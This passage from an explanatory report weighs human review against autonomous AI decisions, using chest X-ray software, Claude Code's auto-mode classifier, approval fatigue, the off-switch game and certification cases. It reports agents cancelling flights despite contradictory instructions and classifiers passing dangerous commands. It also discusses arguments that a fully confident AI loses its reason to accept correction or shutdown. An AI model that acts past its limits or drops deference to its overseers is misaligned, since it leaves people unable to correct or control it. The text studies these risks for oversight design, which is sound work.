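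An outside message that only reported a failure, followed by one chance to repair it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. At least for programming agents, an operator should base the settled label on checks the agent did not write.

The drop from 95% to 51% also explains why an operator should test whole tasks. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is right 99% of the time at each. Then 99% of runs are free of error if the errors all fall in the same few runs, but only 90% are if every error falls in a different run. In both cases, the agent's confidence could be perfectly calibrated at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and reports that errors at different steps were linked in records of real agents. In its experiments, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than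 a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Agents were also overconfident late in long tasks, which did not show up in averages over all stages.

An agent may also act when it has a clear reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and the best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Agents did worst with conflicting evidence, at 28%. They were no more careful when the task involved changing something than when it was only a request for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

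In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already received that reason and went ahead anyway. A model that could complete the first version of a task pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop at the second. These models date from before the summer of 2026. Newer ones may do better, but an operator cannot infer that from their higher scores on ordinary tasks.

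Some evidence is more encouraging. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found every model they tested overconfident, but most predicted their own success better than chance, and some became less overconfident after failing. The models also made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt, given their inflated estimates, so better estimates should lead directly to better decisions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent when its confidence at each step matches the task's eventual outcome, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of that outcome. This training needs many tasks with known outcomes, which an operator can also use for the threshold test.

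### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by Oxipit, is one of the few medical products sold to act automatically. It examines a chest X-ray and, if it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, issues a normal report that no radiologist has checked. It passes every other image on for human review. ChestLink was the first product to receive European certification for this use, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). British rules still require a person to sign each report.

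*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three specialists in chest imaging determined the correct answers, finding 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, 617 of them critically so, and 429 normal.

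ChestLink labelled 120 of the normal X-rays and 10 of the abnormal ones as normal. Its *sensitivity*, the share of abnormal X-rays that it did not label normal, was therefore 99.1%, and for critical ones it was 99.8%. Coverage was 130 out of 1,529, or 8.5%. (The published figure of 7.8% counts only the 120 that it got right.)

The system's sensitivity was 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 settled conclusions were wrong, which is 7.7%. The 0.9% miss rate implied by that sensitivity is the number of mistakes divided by all the abnormal X-rays, most of which a radiologist would see anyway. Someone deciding whether to skip review needs to divide instead by the X-rays that nobody would see.

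Most of those mistakes may have been harmless, since "abnormal" included minor and long-standing changes. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes one critical miss, a faint shadow suggesting pneumonia. One critical miss in 130 is a rate of 0.8%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be above 3%.

The error rate depends heavily on who the patients are. In this sample, 72% had abnormal X-rays, which is typical of a hospital rather than a screening clinic. If ChestLink performed equally well where only 18% of X-rays were abnormal, about 0.7% of its settled conclusions would be wrong. Coverage would also rise, as it did among the Danish outpatients, where it was 11.6% according to RSNA (2023), the radiologists' society that published the study.

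A buyer cannot assume these results hold for another product, even one from the same company. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, which Oxipit sells to assist radiologists. In a mostly outpatient group, ChestEye labelled 1,089 of 1,470 X-rays clear, and 93 of those had findings. This means 8.5% of its clear labels were wrong, which is close to ChestLink's rate only because far fewer of ChestEye's patients had findings. ChestEye missed 35% of the X-rays with findings, while ChestLink missed fewer than 1%.

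A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), shows the trade-off between coverage and errors on real patients. It adapted a different company's tool to estimate the probability that an X-ray showed something remarkable, ignoring minor findings. The table is calculated from the study's published percentages for 1,961 patients, so the numbers of missed X-rays are approximate.

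| Sensitivity | X-rays settled | Coverage | Remarkable X-rays missed | Error rate among settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 180 | 9% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 356 | 18% | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 410 | 21% | 25 | 6.1% |

The step from 99.0% to 98.0% is a poor bargain. It settles 54 more X-rays, and about 13 of them show something that matters.

Error counts also don't measure how serious the errors are. When the researchers set the tool to miss as many remarkable X-rays as the hospitals' radiologists had, its misses were critical in 2.2% of cases and theirs in 1.1%, according to HCPLive. Louis Plesner, who led both studies, thought this was because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation. He concluded that software issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the standard of care. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude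 Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) reports that the tool made no more critical misses than the radiologists once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

A patient may need further tests even when a report correctly calls their X-ray normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan although the X-ray is clear. They add that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, so two suppliers could claim the same accuracy while defining "normal" differently.

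Both Danish studies ran the software on existing X-rays from January 2020, so no patient was sent home because of an automatic report. The X-rays were taken weeks before Covid-19 reached Denmark and changed what hospitals saw on chest X-rays. Plesner told RSNA that hospitals should test such a system on current patients before adopting it widely.

In the first study, the radiologists' original reports look much worse than ChestLink's results. The radiologists identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. They missed 39 critical X-rays, while ChestLink settled one. This comparison somewhat overstates ChestLink's advantage, because a radiologist may leave an old scar out of a report if it doesn't matter, and ChestLink reached its high sensitivity by escalating more than 90% of the images, including 309 of the 429 normal ones. An operator also cannot tell from the totals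 whether a radiologist would have caught the ten abnormal X-rays that ChestLink settled. That would require the radiologists' results on just the 130 images ChestLink settled.

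## Measuring what human review would have caught

Ordinary records rarely show how many of a system's wrong decisions a reviewer would have caught, because a mistake that a reviewer misses looks like any other approved case until it harms someone. The usual remedy is to plant known mistakes among real work and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in 2026 with people approving a coding agent's actions.

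### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code is an agent that edits software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked permission before each command or file change. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, low-risk actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier is separate from the agent whose actions it reviews, although Anthropic makes both.

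Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a comparison with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

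The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The overlaps Anthropic reports are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode wrongly allowed 116 commands, and testers refused six of them, about 5%. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Someone deciding whether to drop review behind this classifier should therefore use 5% as the catch rate for human review, though with only six refusals the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Keeping both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone.

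If human review of the renewal service caught 5% of errors instead of 75%, dropping it would cause $8,000 of harm a year instead of $120,000.

People also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up a larger share of the late results. Habit or tiredness is still the most likely explanation for most of it.

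### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when the agent works longer without stopping. In the same article, it advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). An outside vendor recorded the testers' choices, but no independent group has repeated the experiment.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to read each command than a developer who might delete her employer's database. But they knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how expert they were, which matters because someone who seldom uses a command line may not recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but according to the software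 developer Simon Willison, the caption of its chart calls them paid developers.

Developers on their own projects would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. Some may, but the gap is so wide that the artificial setting probably doesn't explain all of it. The 13.6% figure is much less certain, and an operator shouldn't apply it to pharmacists or radiologists.

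In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

A catch rate can also overstate how well a system works if the system blocks too much. A classifier that refused every command would have scored 100% in this experiment, which did not measure false alarms by either side. Anthropic's figures from March provide some of the missing data.

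| Test set | What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second rechecks whatever the first flags. Anthropic accepted more misses to get rid of most false alarms, the same trade-off as lowering a threshold. The 17% is the most realistic of the three miss rates but also the least precise, because with 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most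 of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not regard the two figures as contradictory.

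Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance left auto mode little to add. Neither company's published results include people reviewing the same attacks, so they don't show whether auto mode is better than human review. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

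### Harm in real sessions

In its other comparison with people, Anthropic used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

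This evidence is closer to ordinary use than the experiment was, but much harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled, or may have saved manual approval for their riskiest work. A model did the grading, and it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

The restriction to flagged sessions could reverse the result. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 4,000 of the automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would have occurred in about 63 manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 96 automatic ones (2.4% of 4,000). To tell whether anything like this happened, we would need to know the share of all sessions that the monitoring flagged in each mode.

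### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is developers' term for the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's main evidence for it is that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of commands.

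Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Those users had no review for auto mode to replace. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

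In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). Heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more, but a clear difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results give little reason to expect that a warning or a training course will restore attention.

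Less scrutiny can also be a sensible response to a better agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier cause, but they didn't measure the code's quality and can't rule out that it improved. Planting mistakes for reviewers to catch would have shown which explanation was right.

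A record of past approvals is poor grounds for permitting automatic action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a pharmacist has approved 500 statin renewals in a row, the operator has learned very little about whether those renewals were right.

### Reviewing plans instead of single commands

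Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to run a single command. They seem to pay attention to plans, which suggests moving review from single commands to plans.

The reason may be that a user knows what she wants and can tell when a plan would do something else, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and has to be done dozens of times a day. Wu and colleagues' survey fits this explanation. Developers mostly stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

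Users may have rejected many of the 39% because they wanted to adjust a reasonable plan, not because they saw a danger, and no experiment has measured how many dangerous plans people stop. Plans also leave out details. "Remove unused test data" is a sensible step, and a user who approves it can't know that the agent will later mistake a shared database for a test copy, so a person or another system still has to check the command itself.

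*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action, and reports that Microsoft wants agents to escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but it won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The remaining requests also need to show the consequences, such as how many rows a command will delete and whether a backup exists.

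In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way no automatic check revealed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks. A case that an autonomous system settles wrongly usually resembles the hidden defects, because the system would probably have escalated it if anything had looked wrong.

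Users who let an agent act without approving each action may still watch it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users in that study approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Counting only refused prompts leaves out those interruptions.

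In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and said that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reading every command. In August, it made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans but still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

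### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias affects people with far more training than a tester in an online study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

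Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. The second average includes three cases with sound suggestions. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, they scored only about 62% on the cases with errors. The suggestions were optional, but about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

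A common proposal for making reviewers more critical is to explain the machine's reasoning to them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another approach is to have reviewers decide first, because people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). A pharmacist could write down a dose before the renewal service shows her its conclusion. She would need more time per request, but she would have her own answer to compare with the system's.

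In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 23.9% of one AI system's wrong outputs and 27.4% of another's, so they distrusted roughly three-quarters of the mistakes. But they also distrusted 4.6% of the first system's correct outputs and 52.9% of the second's. A reviewer who rejects half of the correct outputs will catch many errors but will also cause a lot of delay and unnecessary work.

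Evidence from pathology is more favourable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI assistance. Only 12 readings, or 0.2%, met the trial's definition of harm from adopting an AI error, and assistance improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. These results are a good reason to give pathologists the software, but the 0.2% doesn't measure how many of the software's mistakes they would catch, because it is a share of all readings, including those in which the software was right.

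### What follows from weak review

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribed such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the proposal.

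Weak human review is an argument for automatic action only if the system is acceptable without any reviewer. Supporters of automatic action cite weak review as a reason to keep the system and drop the reviewer. On Green's argument, however, an agency that defended its algorithm by promising that a person would catch the mistakes loses that defence if the person doesn't catch them. In Michigan, the weakness of the staff's review was no reason to let the system accuse people of fraud unaided.

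Later work has been less pessimistic about reviewers. Chiodo and colleagues, who cite Green, agree that adding a person does not fix everything, but they trace most failures to other causes. They sort failures into five groups, and only one consists of human weaknesses such as fatigue and automation bias. The others come from the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressure. They also cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer understands the system, has the self-control to act on her own judgement, has the power to intervene and wants what the oversight is meant to achieve. Operators can do something about most of these conditions, so a low catch rate may reflect the arrangement more than people's general ability. Green's demand for evidence still applies, since an operator who claims to have met the conditions has to show that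 reviewers catch mistakes.

Weak review is also unfair to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Accounts of the accident focused much more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

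A developer who approves a destructive command as the fifty-first prompt of her session is in a similar position. Her employer can produce a log showing that she approved it, although Anthropic's testers stopped only about one such command in 20 at that stage. Even a reviewer who stops nothing is useful to an organisation, because she can take the blame. Some organisations therefore have a motive to keep a worthless review and avoid finding out how little it catches.

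### Planting mistakes in an operator's own service

An operator can adapt Anthropic's design and fix its main weaknesses. The renewal service could plant wrong renewals in its pharmacists' normal queue. If a pharmacist approved one, the service would intercept the order before it reached a pharmacy. The pharmacists should know that this sometimes happens, but not when. Managers should use the results to judge the review process, not to rank individual pharmacists, who would otherwise learn to hunt for planted requests.

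The planted mistakes should resemble the requests that the service decides wrongly. Its test on 10,000 past requests found only eight such mistakes at the chosen threshold, so pharmacists from outside the service would have to write more. About 100 planted mistakes would measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Spread over a year, that is one per 1,000 requests, too few to put the reviewing pharmacists on alert. The operator should also count how many correct renewals the reviewers refuse.

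The same test can help show whether the review is worth repairing. The operator could give pharmacists more time and access to the hospital record for a random half of the planted mistakes, and for a random share of ordinary requests so that the extra time doesn't reveal which requests are planted. If the catch rate rises from 20% to 70%, the service should repair its review before it considers dropping it. If the rate stays near 20%, the pharmacists' time would probably do more good elsewhere, provided that patients could accept the service's own error rate with nobody checking.

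## Choosing who certifies the label

Whoever certifies the renewal service's settled label vouches for 80,000 orders a year that nobody will read, while a pharmacist who signs a renewal vouches for one patient's tablets. Six candidates could certify the label, but each falls short on knowledge of the cases, independence or the means to answer for harm.

| Certifier | What it knows | What could bias or mislead it | Who pays if the label is wrong |
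|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | The record in front of it | It grades its own work | Its owner |
| The developer | The design and the test history | It sells more if buyers accept the label | The developer, if a contract or court requires it |
| The organisation using it | Its own patients and records | It saves the cost of review | Usually the organisation |
| An independent assessor | Whatever the client lets it see | The client usually chooses and pays it | The assessor, within the limits of its contract |
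| A regulator | What applicants submit, across many products | It may depend on the developer's expertise | Rarely the regulator |
| A mechanical proof checker | One stated property | Somebody may have stated the wrong property | Whoever relied on the proof |

### The off-switch game

Having the system certify the label itself takes the least effort, and there is a reasonable argument for trusting it. A system that is uncertain whether it is right has its own reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell set out this argument mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either let it act or switch it off.

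Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who can tell the two cases apart, that person will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The robot therefore gains 5 by deferring instead of acting at once, even if nobody has ordered it to defer.

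That gain depends on a reliable reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones, waiting for review is worth about 3.8 to the robot, which is less than acting without it.

The gain also depends on the probability q that the robot assigns to the bad case. Deferring to a perfect reviewer has an expected gain of 50 × q, so if asking reduces the payoff by 1, the robot asks only when q is above 2%. This matches the 98% confidence threshold that the earlier formula gives for a review loss of 1 and a mistake loss of 50.

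Now suppose the robot becomes convinced that the bad case is impossible. It then calculates that acting and deferring are both worth 10, so even the slightest drawback to asking is enough to make it act. If the true probability is still 10%, deferring would be worth 5 more per action than acting. The robot's mistake therefore leads it to skip the review that could have corrected it.

This is the main objection to self-certification, and it applies equally to mistakes about facts, such as a patient's kidney function. How often a system asks for help depends on its estimate of its own errors, and the tests of programming agents described earlier showed how poor those estimates can be.

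### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this kind of doubt eventually ends. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, because people know something it doesn't. But it would do better to observe and question them until it had learned everything it could, and then act on its own. At that point it would be fully updated and have no further reason to defer. If its way of learning was flawed, it may have reached the wrong answer and lost its reason to accept correction at the same time.

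Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has something to learn from people, but learning the colour does not correct its certainty about making paperclips, which nobody wanted.

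The renewal service could fail in a similar way if it learned from pharmacists' approvals. If pharmacists approved enough requests without reading them, the service's confidence would rise until it no longer sent requests for review, even though those approvals contained no information about the tablets.

A certifier has to distinguish a system that has really learned what people want from one that is equally confident but wrong, and can't do so from their descriptions of themselves, which would be the same. This problem remains even if the first system no longer needs correcting and nothing would be lost if it stopped deferring.

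Another reply is that designers can prevent the system from ever becoming certain. If the robot in the example always assigned at least a 1% probability to the bad case, its estimated gain from deferring would always be at least 0.5, and it would keep asking as long as asking reduced the payoff by less than that. This works only if the designers included the real danger among the possibilities the system considers. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed examples in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible goals removed the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

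Defenders of Russell's approach also point out that a system with a fixed, wrong goal would be no easier to correct, while an uncertain one accepts correction while it learns. This seems right. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to rely on a system's doubts as the only safeguard, but it doesn't favor a system without doubts. An operator can still use the system's confidence estimates if somebody else measures their accuracy.

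### The Boeing 737 MAX and the developer's assumptions

Developers know their systems best, and aviation regulators have long relied on that knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Boeing also came to approve new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

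MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. A false reading set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

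Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds. A committee of the House of Representatives later reported that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had simulated the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that triggered it. That failure also sets off several other cockpit alarms, and pilots in the real emergency had to work out what was happening amid them.

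During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the assessment Boeing had submitted to the FAA still contained the old figure.

Boeing had in effect assumed that pilots would catch nearly every wrong activation of MCAS, and it used that assumption to justify software that acted on one sensor. It also had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots, and a prominent new system would have made that requirement more likely.

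The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require the agency to hire about 10,000 more employees and spend $1.8 billion. Outsiders would still need the developer to explain the design. A cheaper approach is to have the developer supply the evidence and someone else decide whether to accept the most important assumptions. For MCAS, that person could have asked what happens when the sensor fails. The revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.

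Liability did not make Boeing careful enough. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company that believes its own safety assumptions does not expect a crash, so the prospect of paying for one has little effect on what it tests.

### A regulator that tested eye-screening software

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, while those who test negative return to the clinic for another test in 12 months, and no specialist looks at their photographs in the meantime.

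IDx, the company that made the software, tested it in primary care, where it would be used. Ten sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff without experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training. Experts at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades were used as the correct answers. The trial's targets, fixed in advance, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the software cleared.

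The analysis covered 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial's published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, are adjusted for how it recruited patients. In total, the software cleared 581 people, a coverage of 71%, and was wrong about 25 of them, an error rate of 4.3%.

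An error rate of 4.3% would be disastrous for the renewal service. It is more acceptable in eye screening because retinopathy usually develops slowly, the patient should return within a year, and many people with diabetes skip eye examinations altogether. The FDA could judge whether the rate was acceptable without earning more by approving it, which is the strongest reason to involve a regulator.

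A regulator sees much less of what happens after it authorises a system. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, but it cannot watch every clinic. As with ChestLink, the share of settled cases that are wrong depends on how many of a clinic's patients have the disease. That share could also rise sharply if staff took poor photographs.

The clinic is in the best position to discover this, so certification by a regulator does not replace local testing. But the organisation using a system saves money on every review it skips, so it should run the local test and report the results to someone who doesn't share in the savings. The organisation will also usually be held responsible for the system's mistakes. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare, and in 2024 the airline in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that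 the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR did not determine who would compensate a patient whose retinopathy the software missed. Its developer, IDx, said it accepted responsibility for the software's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. This liability gives developers, who can improve the software, a reason to do so, although a clinic would presumably still be responsible for using it on the wrong patients.

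Regulators in the United States rarely pay damages over their certification decisions. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the government over the FAA's alleged negligence in certifying an aircraft.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mechanical proof checker gains nothing from a favourable result, and it can certify a program even when nobody trusts the supplier. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the method, which has four steps.

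1. The person who will run the program publishes a safety rule, such as a ban on reading memory outside a given area.
2. The supplier writes the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The recipient's software works out, from the program and the rule, which logical statement has to be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker verifies that the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the program can run without further checks of that rule.

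Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows. In experiments that Necula and Peter Lee published in 1996, the check took one to three milliseconds for small programs that filter network traffic. If a supplier alters the program after writing the proof, the check fails unless the altered program also obeys the rule. An AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and nobody would need to trust its confidence in either.

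The proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote. A network filter proven to stay within its own memory can still block the wrong messages. An engineer might prove that the renewal service never orders more than the maximum dose in a published table and never sends the same order twice, but no proof about the software can establish that the table is right or that the patient's latest kidney test is in the record. Similarly, a valid proof that Robodebt's software correctly divided annual income by 26 would not have made the debts lawful.

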